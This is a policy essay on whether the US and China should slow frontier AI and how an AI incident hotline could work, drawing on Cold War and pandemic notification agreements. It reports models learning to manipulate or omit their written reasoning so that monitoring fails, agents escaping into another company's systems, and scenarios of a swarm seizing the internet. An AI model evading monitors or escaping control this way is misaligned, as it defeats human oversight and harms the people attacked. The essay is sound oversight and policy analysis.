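McGuire's advice to widen the American lead before negotiating makes sense only if there is time to do it. In September 2026, some of the people building the most advanced models argued that time was short. On 6 September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and asked the whole industry to slow down.

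They argue that the main danger comes from the speed of development, so a guardrail that doesn't slow development can reduce that danger only a little. Researchers outside the companies have developed this argument in more detail.

### Why speed might be the main danger

The argument starts with the gap between what an AI system can do and how well its makers can control it. Suppose companies will build a model with some dangerous ability in one year, but safety researchers need two years to learn how to monitor it reliably. For a year, companies would be running a system that nobody could properly check. A hotline between the two countries would not shorten that period, but delaying the model by a year would eliminate it.

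Amodei gives two reasons for thinking the gap is growing. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face incident, which he says was not just one company's failure, since milder versions happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

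Pachocki offers more specific evidence. OpenAI checks its advanced models mainly by reading the steps they write as they work through a problem. It tries not to reward or penalise what they write there, so that training gives them no incentive to hide anything. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair this method, but OpenAI's tests show that it is becoming less reliable as models improve. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

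The evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning to the agents. The number of experiments also doesn't show how much faster the models improve. Similarly, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" development. They see good evidence that laboratories are moving towards fully automated research, but find it less clear how much this speeds up gains in ability.

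Safety research also depends on the progress it is supposed to catch up with. Pachocki points out that researchers could only start reading models' reasoning once they had built models that reasoned in writing. Amodei accepts this about the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of those models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On his argument, a slowdown would achieve little unless laboratories used the time for this research.

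### Why a warning could come too late

A notification comes after something has already gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for a week before anyone at OpenAI connected them to the attack. The harm was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm of agents that behaved similarly could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months of his essay, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

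A warning also helps only if the government that receives it can act on it, for example by shutting down servers or closing off a network. Those steps work against an intruder operating from one place, but they would work much less well against an AI system that had copied itself to computers in dozens of countries. By then, Beijing would probably have noticed the problem without a warning from Washington.

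In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why such copying would be hard to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can then run it. The files of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted every copy probably could not prove it to a rival. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is much easier than containing one.

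This is a strong argument against relying on a hotline for the worst case, but it applies to a loss of control that is both severe and fast, which nobody has yet seen. The figure of six to twelve months is Amodei's own judgment. The July agents were active for several days, and similar activity had left traces inside OpenAI since May. If a worse escape developed at that pace, an early call could still prevent a lot of harm.

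### Why neither country wants to slow down alone

Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not claiming the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research, especially in the short term. Governments face similar competitive pressure, with military power at stake as well as revenue. Barnett concludes that a state that slows down by itself risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint of almost any kind needs assurance that the others are slowing too.

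In his essay, Amodei warned that the United States and everyone else would be in grave danger if China took the lead, but he also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that the American lead limits how much the democracies can pace development by themselves.

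Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the American lead averages only about seven months. The remaining time would have to come from China slowing down as well, or from a wider lead.

mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone after all, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. There is something to this. Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, so an American slowdown would also hold them back to some extent, and the seven months would last longer than the simple subtraction implies. But the laboratories also do research of their own, and a slowdown of two years would probably outlast the cushion.

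*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on international relations to identify three dangers in a race. A rival may overtake the country that started it. The race may cause a war, either because a government misjudges its strength, since AI is harder to count than missiles, or because it fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Humanity may also lose control of the technology, in which case the winning country would not be in charge either.

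Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, loud American declarations of a race could push China into one. They want the United States to avoid setting off such a race and to improve AI safety, both alone and with others. This is milder than a treaty, and Washington could begin without Beijing's consent.

### What the advocates ask for

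Amodei proposes three steps, and says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

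In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed the September essay. But Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent accidents during internal testing, where the July incident began.

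Pachocki wants binding "safety bars", standards that a company must meet to continue development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist, and he calls on governments everywhere to make international coordination a top priority.

The most detailed plan for the two governments comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes an agreement, called Plan A, in which the United States and China slow down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

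Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how, if the deal collapsed, each side could disable the computing power that the other had added since signing. Chips would carry kill switches that the rival controls, or the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without attacking its rival's territory and starting a world war. It is hard to imagine either government accepting this today, and the planners know it. They put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent and the chance of a race at full speed at 25 to 50 percent, according to Timewell. They are recommending Plan A, so the low odds don't refute it, but the odds do matter to anyone deciding how much effort to spend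 on more modest guardrails.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They were motivated by the view of many experts that future AI has around a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some benefits of AI and that the United States would give up its lead. They also include a version that builds up to the full agreement in stages.

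The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then after two years it would take about 11,000 at the low estimate and fewer than 30 at the high estimate, too few for inspectors to find.

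Barnett asks governments to keep the option of limits open in case they later conclude they need them, rather than decide on limits now. He sorts the ways of losing that option by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could reverse a refusal of international inspections or weak enforcement, but the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of much more efficient training methods is almost impossible to undo. Tracking advanced AI chips is still practical because a few factories make nearly all of them and most of them are in a few large data centres.

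He expects the downsides of acting now to be relatively small. That is plausible for keeping records of chips but less so for training methods, since slowing their improvement would mean restricting research, which neither government has shown any interest in doing.

A slowdown also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight international agreements, including nuclear arms treaties, and found that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends limiting development for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when it could safely resume. Without such a plan, companies would have reason to suspect that a temporary limit was permanent.

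### Washington's refusal and the less careful rival

Trump rejected the September calls within days, mainly on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported. He also thought the warnings were exaggerated. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks his instinct is right.

The administration's alternative is for companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei, signed a voluntary White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating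 ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei noted that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So the White House has accepted a voluntary form of his first step, but none of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Trump's reason is a good argument against a long American slowdown that China does not join, but hardly any advocates of a slowdown want that. It applies to a mutual slowdown only if China would cheat and nobody would catch it in time, as David Sacks claimed in September. The strength of that claim depends on what inspectors could detect.

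A related worry is that if the developers who take safety seriously slow down and the others don't, the first truly dangerous system will come from someone who took fewer precautions. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. American officials can point to tests in which a Chinese model was much easier to trick into giving harmful answers than American ones. But the most serious known escape happened at an American company, so it isn't obvious which country is less careful. The same worry applies between companies, but a law binding all of them would remove it.

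Pachocki sees another objection to his own side. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them, since AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. He sees a narrow window for using the best models to secure critical infrastructure, but says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A slowdown that stopped new training and let defenders use existing models would keep part of this benefit, though it would leave them exposed to anyone who ignored the rules.

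### Doubts about the danger and the prize

Some critics doubt that AI will change the world as fast as both racers and advocates of restraint assume. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they affect an economy or an army. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race would still face a rival it could not safely attack.

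In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises similar doubts about Amodei's argument. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

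This is a good objection to racing because it weakens the case for winning whether or not AI proves as decisive as Amodei fears. If it is less decisive, a Chinese lead would be tolerable, and if it is as decisive as he fears, the worry about controlling it gets worse. But a less powerful technology is also less likely to cause a catastrophe, which would weaken the case for a treaty as severe as the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

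AI Impacts makes the opposite complaint, that company leaders exaggerate how hard a mutual pause would be. It argues that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all say AI poses a huge danger, could talk to each other and to Xi. This argument underrates the obstacles, since the companies need legal permission to coordinate and none of the four can commit the American government. Still, it is reasonable to ask these leaders about such talks, because they blame the race while taking part in it.

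### Where the two camps overlap

Sheehan and others who favour guardrails alongside the race think small steps have to come first, because the two governments lack the trust and experience for anything larger. Most advocates of a slowdown agree about the order. Amodei puts global coordination last, though he says the steps need not be strictly in sequence, and Scher and colleagues would phase in their limits. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China.

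They differ about how long the small steps can take. *The scramble* does not expect a multiyear process to build a technical bureaucracy. Its scenario begins with an emergency meeting in which the president must make critical decisions quickly, and moves through three phases towards a deal with China, starting with an interim agreement. On this view, a modest dialogue is useful because the officials would already know each other when the emergency came, a point Sheehan could accept.

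Some advocates of restraint think Amodei doesn't go far enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence, meant to set a good example, leads other companies to race too. He also thinks the safety standards Anthropic is trying to spread are badly inadequate.

Embedded evaluators are the proposal most useful to both camps. Amodei wants them mainly so that others can verify a slowdown, but they would also report incidents. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs in May might have recognised the agents' activity weeks before the attack, and an incident channel would otherwise lack that information. Under the White House accord, however, the outside reviewers report to a committee of the company's own board, so American officials would still learn of an escape only if the company chose to tell them.

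## Would the channel be used in a crisis? The record of earlier hotlines and notification agreements

Even if American officials learn in time that an AI system has escaped, they still have to warn Beijing, and someone there has to take the message. Washington and Moscow had several arrangements for such warnings during the Cold War and kept using them even when relations were very bad. Washington and Beijing have set up at least half a dozen since 1998, but Beijing has not answered in most of their crises. An AI channel could also go unanswered in a crisis.

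### The hotline of 1963

The Moscow-Washington hotline gave the two leaders a fast written link but did not require them to report anything. The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had suggested a direct line in 1958, but the governments agreed on one only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed them how slow ordinary diplomacy was. The Soviet embassy in Washington still sent its cables through a commercial telegraph office, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, as Ruhl recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). The negotiators chose a teletype over a telephone because leaders talking live might lose their tempers or be misled by a bad translation, as Simon and Simon explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017).

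The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. Until then it had carried only New Year's greetings. The American terminal turned out to be in the Pentagon, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House, according to the website The Liberty Incident. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent his first message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time on 5 June, and President Lyndon Johnson answered at 8:57, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. The two leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days.

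The message most like an incident notification came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin that aircraft from an American carrier were flying to the ship only to investigate. Without that explanation, Moscow might have thought the United States was entering the war. This was the only exchange of the war that the United States began.

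The hotline was less useful for diplomacy. Simon and Simon point out that neither side used it from 12 May to 4 June, when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran and war might still have been prevented. They judge it a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because the leaders' messages travelled faster than the ordinary diplomatic reports from which they could have learned what was happening. They count 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War. Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, nonetheless called the link "invaluable in major crises" in 1983.

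None of this slowed the rivalry. The superpowers kept arming opposite sides in the Middle East, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

### The accidents agreement of 1971

In the 1971 accidents agreement, eight years after the hotline was set up, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They made the same promise about unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems. They also agreed to give advance notice of certain missile launches and to send urgent messages over the hotline. Ruhl suggests an AI Incidents Measures Agreement on this model.

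No known accident has tested the first of these promises. The promise about warning systems became relevant on 26 September 1983, when Soviet equipment mistakenly showed five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. As far as the public record shows, Moscow did not tell Washington at the time.

Petrov's judgment was right, and Soviet officials could have argued that they did not need to report a false alarm they had already recognised, because it posed no risk of war. The agreement's weakness as a model for AI is that it left the government with the embarrassing information to decide whether the event was dangerous enough to mention. An engineer who has just contained an escaped AI agent could just as easily conclude that the danger has passed.

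### The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, practised attacks on each other, and sometimes collided. A Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea in May 1968 after several close passes over an American carrier. The United States proposed talks that year, the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972.

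Most of the agreement is rules of conduct. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations and may not simulate attacks, and each navy must publish warnings before doing anything dangerous on the high seas. When a captain breaks the rules, the other navy complains through its naval attaché, and delegations led by naval officers review the year's incidents at an annual meeting.

The usual evidence that the U.S.-Soviet agreement worked is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, a figure given in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). That drop probably overstates the agreement's effect. A National Defense University study notes that incidents had already fallen sharply in late 1968 and 1969, without an agreement, then rose in 1970 when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships. A comparison that starts near a peak is likely to show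 a fall with or without an agreement, and relations were also improving generally in 1972. The totals also depend on how incidents are defined. The Naval Historical Foundation (2018) reports that one history of these encounters lists only about 250 over a much longer period.

Better evidence comes from cases where one navy complained and the other changed its behaviour. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. Winkler recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that the United States protested through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped. Earlier that year, Navy Secretary John Lehman had told reporters that Soviet harassment stopped when the Americans raised it at the annual meetings, and that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after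 Soviet complaints.

The meetings also continued through crises that ended most other military contact. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials accused Soviet forces of violating the agreement eight times around one ship, the USS Harlan County. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow could call the postponement a breach, and that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went, but turned down lavish entertainment outside the capital. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the Soviet officers kept reminding their guests that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The one notable delay, of six months, came in 1985 after the killing of an American officer in East Germany.

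Secrecy helped the agreement work. US Navy staff had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers going to the meetings, according to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. The Soviet navy also had a selfish reason to protect the agreement, because it was the only Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart.

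Both fleets kept building ships and spying on each other under the agreement, which made the spying safer. But it has not restrained a government that wants an encounter to be dangerous. In February 2017, when the agreement was still in force, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of an American destroyer in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987

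The most heavily used channel had a narrower role than its sponsors wanted. In 1983 a working group started by the senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would manage nuclear crises and discuss military doctrine. According to CIA reports from the negotiations, the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. The centres opened in April 1988 and mainly passed on notifications required by other agreements, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023).

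The State Department hosts the American centre and the Defence Ministry hosts the Russian one. Arms control treaties set out what each side must report, such as missile movements, and the messages follow agreed formats. In effect, the governments approve the messages when they sign the treaty, so no senior official has to approve each one. Staff work around the clock, translate incoming messages at once and test the line every two hours.

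Traffic through the centres grew from 1,800 messages in the first year, when they served two agreements, to 15,000 in 1997, when they served about 20, according to FAS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. The 1997 figure includes messages to many countries besides Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that these totals don't prove the centres prevented anything, but the totals do show that the line works and that people on both ends read the messages.

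The habit helped on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces and needed to tell Moscow why, but the attack on the Pentagon had cut the normal military link. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the centre explaining that the alert was a response to the emergency and "not directed at Russia". The message fitted no treaty format, but the receiving staff knew how to handle it.

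A 1995 warning sent through another channel shows what can happen without such staff. Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the military. When the early warning system detected the launch, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have delivered the message to the right people, which seems likely because the centre is part of the Defence Ministry.

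The centres opened as the Cold War was ending, so the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was their hardest test. That year Russia sent 891 notifications under New START, the treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States sent 1,182, which is close to normal. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Time reported that year that Russian notifications would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, although both governments kept the line staffed. The line stayed open after the political relationship that produced it broke down, but most of its traffic ended with New START, which expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The remaining notifications are mostly advance notice of missile launches, which *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) calls one of the most important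 tools left for reducing nuclear risk.

Messages about cyber incidents matter most for AI. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for these as well. Between 2017 and 2022 the American centre logged about 12,900 New START messages, but only 26 under its two cyber arrangements, one with Russia and one with European partners. Missile movements are easy to describe and the other side may see them anyway, whereas governments first have to work out who carried out a cyberattack, and often prefer not to say what they know.

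### Why Beijing often does not answer

The United States and China set up a presidential phone link in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when Washington needed these links or tried to reach Beijing in other ways.

| Crisis | What the Americans did | How the Chinese side responded |
|---|---|---|
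| 1999: American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton phoned Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts |
| 2001: a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan | The US ambassador phoned the Foreign Ministry | It took 12 hours to answer |
| 2016: a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | Sailors asked by radio for its return | The ship confirmed receipt, then ignored the request |
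| 2020: Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley called his counterpart | He took the call |
| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Milley and the defense secretary tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| 2023: the US military shot down a Chinese balloon over American waters | The defense secretary called on the Defense Telephone Link | China's defence minister refused the call |

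Elmgren and Koh say calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered in 2001. Either way, Chinese officials were silent in the first hours, when the Americans most needed to know what had happened to their crew.

Freeman and McFarland's article takes its title from the view that Chinese leaders see a hotline as a seatbelt for a speeding driver. On this view, American ships and aircraft will come more often if a collision near the Chinese coast is less likely to lead to war. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring phone call would waste those chances. When the balloon call failed, the Chinese Defence Ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

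Other causes are bureaucratic. Information in the Chinese system is meant to flow down, and an official who talks to foreigners without instructions risks accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer until the top leaders have settled on a position, which can take days. The Defense Telephone Link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. By then, most of the time in which either government would be deciding whether an accident was an attack would have passed.

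The 2020 call worked because Beijing was frightened. Milley reportedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Ruhl counts this among the few publicly known cases in which a US-China hotline seems to have helped. Freeman and McFarland partly credit retired officers and other unofficial contacts, who had told the Pentagon how worried the Chinese were. In the other cases Beijing was angry or embarrassed, and saw nothing to gain from talking quickly. Six cases are a small sample, and successful calls are more likely to stay secret than failed ones, but the pattern is consistent.

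China's failures to answer calls have not led to war. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* finds that in most recent crises both countries tried to de-escalate anyway. But an AI agent loose inside a power company's network may need a faster response than a diplomatic dispute, which can wait a few days.

### The maritime agreement and the cyber hotline

The longest-running arrangement between the two countries is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998, which Godek and Elmgren use as the model for their proposed AI body. Like the Soviet agreement, it provides for regular meetings of officers, but it sets no deadlines for reporting and began without detailed rules for ships. According to the National Defense University study, the Americans wanted to use it for safety procedures, while the Chinese wanted to discuss the political dispute behind the encounters,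 over whether American forces may spy in waters near China at all.

The first serious test of the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement was the Hainan collision in April 2001. Officers discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam in September and again in Beijing in December. The meetings were useful for reviewing the incident, but the American crew had been home since April, after 11 days in Chinese custody.

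The agreement also did not cover many of the later incidents. Pedrozo, who worked on the MMCA negotiations for the Pentagon, says that the overwhelming majority of Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies. Fishing boats and cargo ships also took part. In March 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the sonar cable of an American surveillance ship and then stopped in its path.

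Meetings under the agreement stopped after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The most recent ran from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit. US Indo-Pacific Command described it as talks between operators. According to Global Times, the officers reviewed a year of encounters and chose topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

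The MMCA has lasted 28 years, and Godek and Elmgren are right that the two countries can sustain a narrow dialogue. But its meetings stopped for 20 months when tension over Taiwan was high. A forum that meets in calm periods is good for agreeing on definitions and reviewing old incidents, but it can't serve as the emergency line.

There is less evidence from cyber agreements. In 2014 Beijing suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking revived discussions, and a hotline on cybercrime followed in 2016. Kimmel and others have written about the failure of the promise not to steal trade secrets, but there seems to be no public account of either government using the hotline in a major incident. Secrecy may explain this, but the more likely explanation is the same problem as with the 26 cyber messages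 in the American centre's log, which is that a government that suspects the other of an attack does not expect an honest answer.

### Chernobyl, COVID-19 and the duty to report a disaster

Two multilateral agreements are closer to the AI channel in one respect, because they cover accidents that begin inside a country and spread beyond it.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a state to report immediately any nuclear accident that could release significant radioactivity across a border. The state must notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). When the Fukushima reactors failed in March 2011, Japan informed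 the agency within hours. But in the autumn of 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. The ruthenium release was easier to deny than the Fukushima disaster, which was shown live on television.

The International Health Regulations of 2005 have stricter deadlines, partly because China had been slow to report SARS in 2002 and 2003. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it could become an international emergency. In the most severe test, COVID-19, the WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked for confirmation the next day and received details on 3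 January. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome more than a week before a team in Shanghai published it, without official permission, on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

Part of the delay happened before Beijing had a decision to make. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues, and local officials had good reason to hope the outbreak would fade. Countries that report outbreaks also tend to lose trade and travellers. An AI company that reports an escape may lose customers, and its government may be accused of recklessness, so both have similar incentives to wait.

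Under the health rules, the WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources and ask a government to confirm them. That let it question China on 1 January without waiting for Beijing to notify it. Nobody has such a role between the United States and China on AI, so either government would have to question the other directly.

The rivalry worsened during the pandemic. Washington and Beijing spent 2020 blaming each other for the outbreak, which made further disclosure less attractive to both.

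### What the AI channel has and what it lacks

The channels that worked when relations were bad were run by officers or technical staff, and most were used every week or every year. Most failures came when a politician or defence chief tried to use a line that had been idle for months.

By that standard the AI channel starts badly, because the September texts provide for no routine traffic. The IAPS design includes regular exchanges, and Ruhl suggests notices of major training runs and new military AI systems. Training runs are commercially sensitive, so notices about them are unlikely to start soon. Warnings about flaws in open-source software look like a better beginning, because AI systems now find such flaws in large numbers and the former officials in Kimmel's panel considered this one of the few promising subjects. If the two sides exchanged a few technical notices every week, staff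 would learn each other's formats before a crisis.

Who will operate the line is still unknown. Bessent and He run the dialogue, but neither can staff a line around the clock. If the channel is a phone line between ministers, the record suggests that Beijing will not answer it in a crisis. A text system would suit the Chinese side better. Freeman and McFarland relay Ruhl's suggestion that it include a way to confirm receipt without replying, so that a junior official could show that a message had arrived without committing the government to anything. Gottemoeller and Zhukov warn that Beijing is "not at all accustomed" to routine communication without constant supervision from above. But China already exchanges notices of missile launches with Russia under a standing agreement, so it has some experience with the practice.

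The United States and China are more equally exposed to the dangers of AI than they were to those at sea. The United States spied near China's coast and China could not do the same off California, so safety rules there seemed to Beijing to protect only the Americans. Both countries now have advanced AI developers and depend on much of the same software. But American companies still have the strongest models, so for now a dangerous escape is somewhat more likely to begin in the United States. That should make Beijing more eager to receive warnings, as it was in 2020, but it could also make Washington feel that it is making most of the admissions.

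The AI channel might survive a Taiwan crisis that stopped the MMCA, because it belongs to the trade track. During the August 2022 Taiwan crisis, Beijing suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with Washington but kept its trade contacts. The channel would be more exposed to disputes over chips, which arise every few months.

The United States and China have kept a channel out of such quarrels before. In the 1950s they did not recognise each other, and President Dwight Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons several times, but their diplomats met regularly and quietly until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Freeman and McFarland describe the talks as little more than structured shouting matches, yet the talks are reputed to have lowered the risk of war at several points. An incident line that neither president boasts about would be harder to cancel as a political gesture.

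### Where the comparison breaks down

The US Navy knew where its own ships were, but American officials do not know what is happening inside OpenAI or Anthropic. In July, OpenAI itself needed days to recognise its own agents. The MMCA had a milder version of this problem with fishing boats, because an agreement between two militaries did little about vessels that belonged to neither. An AI channel that binds only governments will have the same gap unless each government can compel its companies to report.

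Attribution is also much easier for missiles and ships than for AI agents. When Johnson told Kosygin why American aircraft were in the air, Moscow could watch them and see whether they behaved as he said. If Washington told Beijing that an AI agent had attacked a Chinese bank by accident, Beijing would have no quick way to check, and an American intelligence agency might well offer the same excuse for a deliberate attack. The explanation would still have some value, because a government caught lying would not be believed the next time. But that discourages lying only if both sides expect to use the line many times, which is another reason for routine traffic.

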